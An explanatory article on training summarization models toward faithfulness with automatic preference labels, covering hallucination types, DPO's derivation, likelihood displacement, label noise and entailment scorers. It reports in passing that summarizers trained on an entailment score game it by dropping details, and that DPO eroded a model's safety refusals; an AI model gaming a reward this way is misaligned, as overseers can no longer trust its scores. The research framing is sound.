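# Training summarizers on automatic faithfulness preferences

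## Unfaithful summaries and the idea of training on preferences

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a document while keeping its main information. Most summarizers today are language models, neural networks that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Most of them write abstractive summaries, which reword the content, rather than extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the document. These abstractive summaries are nearly always fluent, but they may contain material with no basis in the document, which researchers call a hallucination.

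One way to reduce a model's hallucinations is to give it pairs of summaries of the same document and train it toward the one marked as more accurate. People can do the marking, but they are slow and expensive and miss many of the errors, so researchers have used other models instead.

### Faithfulness, truth and two kinds of error

A summary is faithful if the source document supports every statement in it, whatever is true in the world. Take a short invented news item:

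> A fire broke out at a furniture warehouse in Leeds on Tuesday night. Twelve workers escaped unhurt, and firefighters had the blaze under control by dawn.

"Twelve workers were injured in a warehouse fire in Leeds" is an intrinsic error because it contradicts the item. "Faulty wiring started a fire at a Leeds warehouse" is an extrinsic error because the item neither supports nor contradicts it. If investigators confirmed the next day that the wiring was to blame, the summary would be true but still unfaithful, because nobody could have learned the cause from the item. A summary can also be faithful but false, for example if it repeats the item's date of Tuesday and the reporter got the day wrong.

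The two terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which defines intrinsic errors a little more broadly, as any misuse of the document's own material. An example is calling a politician a "former London mayor" when the article names him only as a candidate for the post.

A summarizer may not need to avoid every unsupported statement. A good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and Maynez and colleagues argued that additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary. But their own data weaken the case for allowing additions in practice. Annotators checked the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search and found that more than 90% of the extrinsic errors were false as well as unsupported. Those summaries came from 2020 models, and newer models have more factual knowledge, but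 a reader who has only the summary still can't tell a correct addition from a wrong one.

### How often it happens

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when summarizing. It asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals, using only the information in each article and staying under a fifth of its length. Vectara's own classifier scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

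In the edition launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3% of summaries. Several stronger models did worse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, was at 13.6%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

A second leaderboard, FaithJudge, uses a large language model as the judge and covers tasks besides summarization. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Both leaderboards inherit the mistakes of their automatic graders, so their percentages are best read as rough estimates. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's own account of the work, reports that both classifiers and language-model judges still struggle to identify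 hallucinations.

### The datasets

Five public collections of documents with human-written reference summaries recur in this research:

- XSum: about 227,000 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary.
- CNN/DailyMail: news articles with bullet-point highlights, mostly copied from the article's own sentences.
- Reddit TL;DR: about 120,000 Reddit posts with the short summaries their authors added.
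- SAMSum: about 16,000 messenger-style chats, written for the purpose by linguists, with short summaries.
- DialogSum: about 13,000 everyday face-to-face conversations with summaries.

### Why imitating reference summaries leaves the errors in

The standard way to build a summarizer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce reference summaries word by word. For a document $x$ with reference summary $y$, training minimizes

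$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the reference's next word after the words before it. The loss depends only on how much probability the reference word gets. If the reference has "fire", probability spent on "blaze" costs exactly as much as probability spent on "flood". Nothing in the formula singles out the mistakes that change the facts.

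The references also contain unsupported details. Each XSum reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, which the dataset's creators removed and paired with the rest of the text. Journalists put names, dates and job titles into that sentence and often don't repeat them later. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read each of 500 articles alongside its reference and summaries from four systems. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported. A model that imitates such references well learns to add details that the document lacks.

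Bad references are only part of the explanation, however. Nearly all of their errors were extrinsic, and just 7.4% of the references contained an intrinsic error, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the summaries from the four systems. The models misrepresented material in the source far more often than the journalists did.

The obvious remedy is to remove the unfaithful references from the training data. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They ran an automatic checker over the XSum training set and fine-tuned on the 60% of pairs that passed. Human raters found 31.3% of the resulting summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3% after training on the whole set, a difference well inside the margin of error. The checker had probably passed many unsupported references, since the raters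 accepted only 23.6% of the references they saw from the test set.

### Why general human preferences don't remove them either

Chatbot developers commonly follow SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which one people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people disliked hallucinations enough, this training would solve the problem.

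*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different kinds of error lower people's ratings of a text. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs, including news summaries, for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression of the scores on the errors showed that refusing to answer lowered the score most. False statements and statements that misrepresented the input lowered it much less.

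Part of the reason seems to be that people don't notice the errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either confidently or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and fewer misrepresentations of the input than the researchers did, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. The direction of cause is unclear, but a model trained on such scores could well learn to write in a confident tone.

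Results from trained summarizers fit this. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of GPT-J on Reddit posts using AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness. The version trained with SFT alone scored 89.2. After further training on human preferences, it scored 88.1 with one algorithm and 83.1 with another. Using a different measure, Roit and colleagues found that a summarizer built using human feedback was about as faithful as their own supervised model. Training on general human preferences may not reduce faithfulness much, but it didn't improve it in either comparison.

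### Automatic labels and the four-step pipeline

If people judge a summary's overall quality and overlook its factual errors, an automatic labeler can check only the facts. Two kinds of labeler are common.

The older kind comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. When the document is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, entailment corresponds to a faithful summary, contradiction to an intrinsic error, and neither to an extrinsic error. An entailment scorer is a model trained on this task that scores how well the document supports the summary. Maynez and colleagues found that these scores correlated only moderately with human judgments of faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.43. ROUGE, the usual measure of word overlap with the reference, reached at most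 0.20.

The newer kind is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate a summary, check its sentences one by one, or choose between two summaries. It needs no special training and can explain its choice, but it is sensitive to irrelevant details, such as the order of the summaries in the prompt.

The training procedure has four steps with either labeler. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) provides a recent example.

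1. Generate candidates. The summarizer writes two or more summaries of each document. Ye and colleagues can take, for instance, the two most probable outputs of a search over likely word sequences, which often differ by only a few words.
2. Label them. An automatic scorer or judge assesses each candidate against the document. Ye and colleagues use two inexpensive scorers, one of them based on NLI.
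3. Form pairs. The better-scoring summary becomes the chosen one and the other the rejected one. Here Ye and colleagues apply an agreement filter and discard every pair that the two scorers order differently.
4. Train. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the likelihood of the chosen summary relative to the rejected one.

The preference data require only source documents. No person has to write or compare summaries, so the number of pairs is limited mainly by computing time. The method does depend on the labels being right often enough.

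### From entailment rewards to preference pairs

The pipeline combines ideas that researchers first tried separately. Maynez and colleagues had already used an entailment scorer to choose among the outputs of their four systems, without using it to train any of them. Picking the candidate with the highest entailment probability raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9%, for the best single system, to 31.5%. They also recognized that such a score is easy to game, because a document always entails its own first sentence.

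Others had put entailment into the training itself, at first by comparing a summary with its reference. That is a doubtful standard when the references contain errors. Roit and colleagues compared it with the source document. In their reinforcement learning setup the model writes a summary $y$, receives a reward, and shifts toward outputs that earn more. Over a whole summary the reward comes to

$$(1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y)\;-\;\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

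where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, a frozen copy of the summarizer as SFT left it. The first term pays for entailment. The second charges for drifting away from the starting model, so that the summarizer doesn't forget how to summarize while it chases the score.

On XSum this worked much better than filtering. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, raters judged 56.6% of summaries fully supported, up from 27.3%. They also more often found the summaries concise and focused on what mattered. With a stronger pull toward the starting model ($\alpha$ = 0.2) and less random sampling, only 39.0% were fully supported.

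Two findings complicate this success. First, the summaries got shorter. In 60 cases that Roit and colleagues examined, where a summary had flipped between failing and passing the entailment check during training, 27 involved dropping a detail such as a place or a time. The smallest model they trained, with 220 million parameters, collapsed into summaries about half the length of the references. Second, the scorer was more lenient than human raters, passing 94.7% of the summaries when raters accepted 56.6% of the same ones. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title for a man whom the article merely named. The scorer had accepted most of these, so training on its scores couldn't remove them.

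In the same year, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used AI to label whole pairs of summaries. Google's PaLM 2 read a Reddit post and two summaries, explained which was better, and then answered "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues used the probabilities of the two answers as the label, and ran every pair in both orders to cancel the model's bias toward one position. The labels matched human choices 78% of the time, about as often as human annotators match each other on this data. After reinforcement learning on the AI labels, the model's summaries were preferred by people to the SFT model's 71% of the time. With human labels the figure was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

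Their judge rated overall quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about faithfulness in particular. Lee and colleagues noticed cases where the summarizer trained on human labels invented a detail, such as an age for a post's author, and the other did not. In a blind comparison on 70 examples, the two summarizers showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) based preference labels on factual accuracy and replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, a simpler method. They tested this on biographies and answers to medical questions. They sampled several responses to each prompt and had GPT-3.5 split each response into single claims. A smaller model checked every claim against Wikipedia, and the share of supported claims became the response's score. Any two responses to the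 same prompt with different scores formed a preference pair. Ten biographies of one person yield up to 45 pairs, so 296 people were enough for about 13,000. After DPO on such pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a factual error rate 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than Meta's chat version, which was trained with human feedback.

*FLAME* (2024), a later study of factuality training, also found a tradeoff. Optimizing for factuality alone made models worse at following instructions, but training on preferences for both factuality and instruction following avoided the loss.

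Tian and colleagues aimed for truth, so they needed a reliable text to check each claim against, and they named this requirement as the main limitation of the Wikipedia method. Summarization avoids this problem because every training example includes the document to check the summary against.

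## How direct preference optimization learns from a pair of summaries

RLHF needs two rounds of training, one for the reward model and one for the language model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train for the same goal in a single round. DPO trains the summarizer directly on the pairs, without a reward model, and doesn't require it to generate new summaries during training.

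### From rewards to a loss

The derivation starts with a model of how a judge chooses. Suppose every summary $y$ of a document $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that is higher for better summaries. In the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the probability of choosing one summary over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

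Here $y_w$ is the chosen summary (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). Two summaries with equal rewards each win half the time. A summary whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time.

RLHF then looks for the summarizer $\pi_\theta$ that earns the most reward without drifting too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each document, it maximizes the average, over the summaries that $\pi_\theta$ writes, of

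$$r(x,y) - \beta\, d(y), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $d(y)$ is the change in the summary's log-probability since training began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Roit and colleagues' entailment training has the same form, with the log-probability of entailment as the reward.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ and combining everything into one logarithm turns it into minimizing the average of

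$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all possible summaries. Dividing it by its actual sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize is now the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which training can't change. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when they are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible summarizer by this measure. It multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

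Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. But the formula also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the summarizer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for two summaries of one document, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting the summarizer in training in place of $\pi^*$, and making the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

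$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[d(y_w) - d(y_l)\big].$$

The margin $m$ measures how much more likely the chosen summary has become, relative to the rejected one, since training began. Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs.

### β, the gradient weight and an example

Each training step moves the summarizer's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

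The bracket raises the likelihood of the chosen summary and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient weight, $\sigma(-m)$, sets how much each pair affects the update. It is 0.5 at the start, when the two models are identical, and approaches 0 as the summarizer shifts toward the chosen summary or 1 as it shifts toward the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving the weight out could cause the model to degenerate.

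Suppose that after some training, the log-probability of the chosen summary is 2 higher than under the starting model, and that of the rejected summary is 3 lower. The chosen summary is now about 7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about one-twentieth as likely. The two changes differ by 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5.

| Situation | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
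|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Both down | −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the same difference of 5 would give a margin of 2.5 and a gradient weight of 0.076, so this pair would have little further effect. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the summarizer closer to where it started. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts, and Choi and colleagues also used 0.5 for summarization.

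### When the chosen summary becomes less likely

In the table's last row, the chosen summary has become about 55 times less likely than it was at the start, yet the loss is the same as in the row above because the rejected summary's probability has fallen further. Probabilities sum to 1, so the probability taken from the two summaries must go to other texts, and the loss doesn't depend on which texts those are.

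*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this fall in the likelihood of chosen responses "likelihood displacement." The paper calls it benign when the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. If a summarizer switches from "Twelve workers escaped" to "A dozen workers got out," the meaning stays the same. If it switches to "Twelve workers were injured," training has created an intrinsic error that neither summary in the pair contained.

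The catastrophic kind appeared even in the simplest experiment, which trained small models on a single prompt to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

A little algebra shows why similar pairs are the risky case. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that would raise each one fastest. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the chosen summary's log-probability changes in proportion to

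$$\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

If the summaries have little in common, the second term is small and the chosen summary becomes more likely. If they are nearly identical, the two gradients point in almost the same direction, so the terms nearly cancel. The chosen summary can then become less likely if $g_l$ has the larger norm.

Suppose the chosen summary of the warehouse item is "Twelve workers escaped a fire in Leeds" and the rejected one is "Two workers escaped a fire in Leeds". DPO raises the probability of "workers escaped a fire in Leeds" after "Twelve" and lowers their probability after "Two". The model's internal state is much the same in both places, so lowering one probability tends to lower the other. If the two summaries had begun with the same words, DPO's effects on those words would have cancelled exactly.

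Razin and colleagues turned a similar analysis into a score for finding risky pairs. It uses the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes at each position in a text. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

They ranked the pairs in a large chat dataset by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability when the pairs scored higher, and gained probability on the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the losses, although earlier work had suggested it as the cause. So a small difference in wording isn't a reliable warning sign on its own.

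The rejected response was also often longer than the chosen one in the high-scoring pairs. The same may often be true of pairs labeled for faithfulness, since one common extrinsic error is an added detail, which makes the rejected summary longer. But the experiments used chat data and refusals, so they don't show how often displacement harms summaries that differ in a single fact.

The refusal experiment shows the damage this can do in ordinary use. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each write two responses to every request, and used DPO to favor refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests in the training set, down from 74.4%, because probability had moved from the rejected refusals to compliant responses instead of to the preferred refusals.

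The harm from displacement depends on how many good alternatives exist. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found that DPO tends to worsen mathematical reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. A document usually has many faithful summaries, so benign displacement should be more common in summarization. The effect also depends on which outputs gain probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that, in a 410-million-parameter chat model, probability concentrated on outputs that the model already rated as highly probable. If a summarizer assigns high probability to an unfaithful summary that no training pair contains, DPO could make that summary even more likely.

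Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of displacement on summaries. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs, or passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. They used a weak drift penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). GPT-4 judged overall quality rather than faithfulness, and the results don't show that displacement caused the decline in quality.

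Their theory suggests why the drift penalty doesn't prevent this. The derivation of DPO assumes a penalty that covers every text the model could write. Pipano and colleagues proved that a penalty covering only the summaries in the training pairs gives the same loss. Under that narrower penalty, the best solution leaves every summary in the pairs, including the chosen ones, with at most 37% of its original probability. The result requires only that some other possible summary has at least as high a reward, which is nearly always true.

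### Ways to limit displacement

The most direct remedy is to remove the risky pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rate fell again when they kept more. Filtering this strictly discards at least 85% of the data. It may also remove some of the most precise examples for teaching faithfulness, because near-identical summaries differ in little besides the error.

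Another remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response. In the same experiment, this kept the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less than filtering did.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted chat pairs by the gap between the scores that language models had given the two responses. DPO worked worse on pairs with small gaps than on pairs with large ones. They therefore used DPO on the large-gap pairs, then SFT on the chosen responses from the rest, which gave better results on chat benchmarks than DPO on all the pairs. An automatic faithfulness scorer provides such gaps with no extra work. For summaries, however, the SFT step would teach the model to imitate chosen summaries that scored barely higher than the rejected ones, and some of those chosen summaries would contain errors.

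Pipano and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their version, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of a summary's current probability to its original one. When a chosen summary becomes less likely, its effective $\beta$ rises and counteracts a further fall. Chosen summaries still became less likely on average, but only 4.21% of those that fell in the first epoch kept falling throughout. The change prevented the decline in quality, but GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's only about 51% of the time after one, two and four epochs.

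### What wrong labels do

Automatic labelers sometimes mark the less faithful summary in a pair as chosen, and DPO then trains the summarizer to prefer it.

If all labels are right, the loss falls for as long as the margin grows. With label noise, growth eventually stops paying. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of many similar pairs have flipped labels and that the summarizer favors the truly better summary by the same margin $m$ in all of them. The average loss is

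$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-m).$$

This is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, which gives

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The best margin is about 1.39 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 0.41 for $\varepsilon = 0.4$. At a margin of 1.39, each correctly labeled pair has a gradient weight of 0.2, and each flipped pair has a weight of 0.8 because its label is the opposite of the summarizer's ranking. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ there are four correct pairs for every flipped one, so their gradients cancel. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the summarizer still favors the better summary, but less strongly.

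This calculation assumes that the summarizer treats the pairs alike. But a large model can also reduce the loss on flipped pairs by memorizing them individually and learning to prefer those particular unfaithful summaries. The gradient weight makes this more likely, because flipped pairs get the most weight once the model has learned the correct pattern.

Noise on this scale is common. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% of preferences from both human and LLM annotators to be wrong or ambiguous. It also cites a finding that raising the noise rate by 10% lowered DPO's win rate by as much as 30%.

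### Losses that tolerate noise

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, builds the expected share of wrong labels into the loss for every pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compared it with a loss of their own, robust DPO. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the ordinary loss with the label as given and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. The two versions are

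$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The conservative loss gives each pair a target margin. Its gradient weight is the ordinary weight minus $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 1.39, and training reduces any margin above that. This reduces the benefit of memorizing a flipped pair, but the summarizer also learns less from correctly labeled pairs.

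Robust DPO changes the loss so that, if labels flip at random at the rate $\varepsilon$, its expected value equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Its gradient weight is the ordinary weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so every pair, including the flipped ones, has a stronger effect on the model, and the method relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. In the worked example, with a margin of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ordinary weight of 0.378 becomes 0.178 under conservative DPO and 0.711 under robust DPO.

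Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true rewards. They flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps on these noisy labels, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO also reached 0.99 when trained on clean labels. According to their theory, however, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, which is about 2.8 times as many for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 25 times for $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

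These guarantees hold only if the flips are random and occur at a known rate, but a scorer's mistakes are rarely random. Roit and colleagues' entailment scorer, for example, tended to miss small unsupported additions. A scorer can be right about 80% of all pairs and still be wrong about most pairs of one kind. For that kind, $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half, and all three losses train the summarizer in the wrong direction.

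### F-DPO and factuality labels

Preference labels can also be right about overall quality but wrong about facts. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (January 2026) addressed this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* with a variant called F-DPO. It labels each response $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains a hallucination, then makes two changes to DPO.

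First, it swaps the chosen and rejected responses wherever the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. Then it subtracts a constant from the margin of every pair that now has a factual chosen response and a hallucinated rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w.$$

If both responses have the same label, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the loss is ordinary DPO. The main experiments used $\lambda = 100$. With this value and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin in the worked example would fall from 0.5 to −9.5, and the pair's gradient weight would rise from 0.378 to almost 1. Pairs that differ in factuality thus keep nearly full weight long after they would have lost most of it under ordinary DPO. The loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it does not protect against likelihood displacement.

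Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on about 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 10, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinated. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, including Qwen2-7B, where it rose from 0.182 to 0.238. Swapping the misordered pairs lowered Qwen2-7B's rate to 0.176, close to the rate before training, so those pairs seem to account for the increase. The extra margin alone gave 0.150, and both changes together gave 0.082. F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in every model, although Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO (0.116) than before training (0.098).

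The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers added artificial hallucinations and rebalanced the mix of factual and hallucinated responses, so ordinary DPO may have been trained on more misordered pairs than typical preference data contains. GPT-4o-mini also supplied both the training labels and the grades, though its grades correlated well with human ones on a sample ($r = 0.8$). F-DPO also did better than ordinary DPO on TruthfulQA, a separate test of common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.0% of one set of its multiple-choice questions correctly before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

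None of these tests involved summarization. The labels concerned truth about the world, with no source document to check against. A summarization version would take $h$ from an entailment scorer or an LLM judge. Swapping the summaries in a pair would help if the pairs came from general human preferences, but pairs already ordered by faithfulness would need only the margin.

### PPO, GRPO and KTO

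Three other algorithms often appear beside DPO in comparisons:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The summarizer writes new summaries during training, and PPO shifts it toward those that earn more reward than expected, while limiting how far each update can go. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also learns from newly written summaries but does without the value function. It samples several summaries of each document and compares each one's reward with the group's average.
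- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. Each summary has its own label, good or bad, and training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely, relative to the starting model.

PPO and GRPO can use a faithfulness score directly as the reward, so a large difference between two summaries affects training more than a small one. Ordinary DPO uses only the ranking of the two summaries. KTO suits a judge that passes or fails summaries one at a time. Some variants of DPO apply the loss to single sentences or to several rejected summaries at once.

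## Entailment scorers as labelers, and results on news and Reddit posts

Every loss in the last section depends on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. An automatic pipeline therefore needs a scorer that usually gives the more faithful of two summaries the higher score and uses little enough compute to label many thousands of pairs. Researchers built most available scorers for the slightly different task of deciding whether a single summary contains an error.

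### How the scorers work

An NLI model with ordinary training is poor at checking summaries. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested one on 503 summary sentences they had labeled by hand. It reached a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences that pass and the share of unsupported sentences that fail.

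They trained their own scorer, FactCC, on altered sentences from news articles. They produced correct variants by translating sentences into another language and back, and incorrect variants with rules that swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not". FactCC reached 74.2% on the same test. The replacement names and numbers came from the same article, and none of the rules added a new detail such as faulty wiring. Its training data therefore contained essentially only intrinsic errors, while most errors in XSum summaries are extrinsic. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested FactCC on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated and found an accuracy of 57.6%.

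Laban and colleagues thought that NLI models failed on summaries because of input length. NLI training data consists mostly of single sentences, while a news article may have 30 or more. In one example, given a whole document, an NLI model assigned a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that document sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, the simpler version of the score is

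$$\text{SummaC-ZS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}.$$

Each summary sentence gets the score of its best support in the document, and the summary gets the average. In the example, the three sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67. Deleting the third sentence would raise the average to 0.985, and correcting it perfectly would raise it only slightly more, to 0.99. The score therefore barely rewards keeping a sentence that is hard to get right.

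Taking the maximum also makes the score fragile, because one mistaken entailment among 30 document sentences is enough to pass an unsupported claim. The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the entailment scores for a summary sentence. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, then combines the counts using 50 weights. Laban and colleagues fitted the weights on 10,000 of FactCC's rule-made examples. Across six collections of annotated news summaries, SummaC-Conv reached 74.4% and SummaC-ZS 72.1%.

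Both versions have trouble when a summary sentence combines facts from different parts of the source. "Twelve workers escaped a warehouse fire in Leeds" is faithful to the invented news item, but the warehouse and Leeds are in the item's first sentence and the workers are in its second, so neither sentence alone entails the summary.

AlignScore reduces this problem by comparing each summary sentence with longer passages. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it splits the document into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or word fragments), takes the highest chunk score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. Its underlying model was trained on seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase detection. It otherwise calculates scores the same way as SummaC-ZS.

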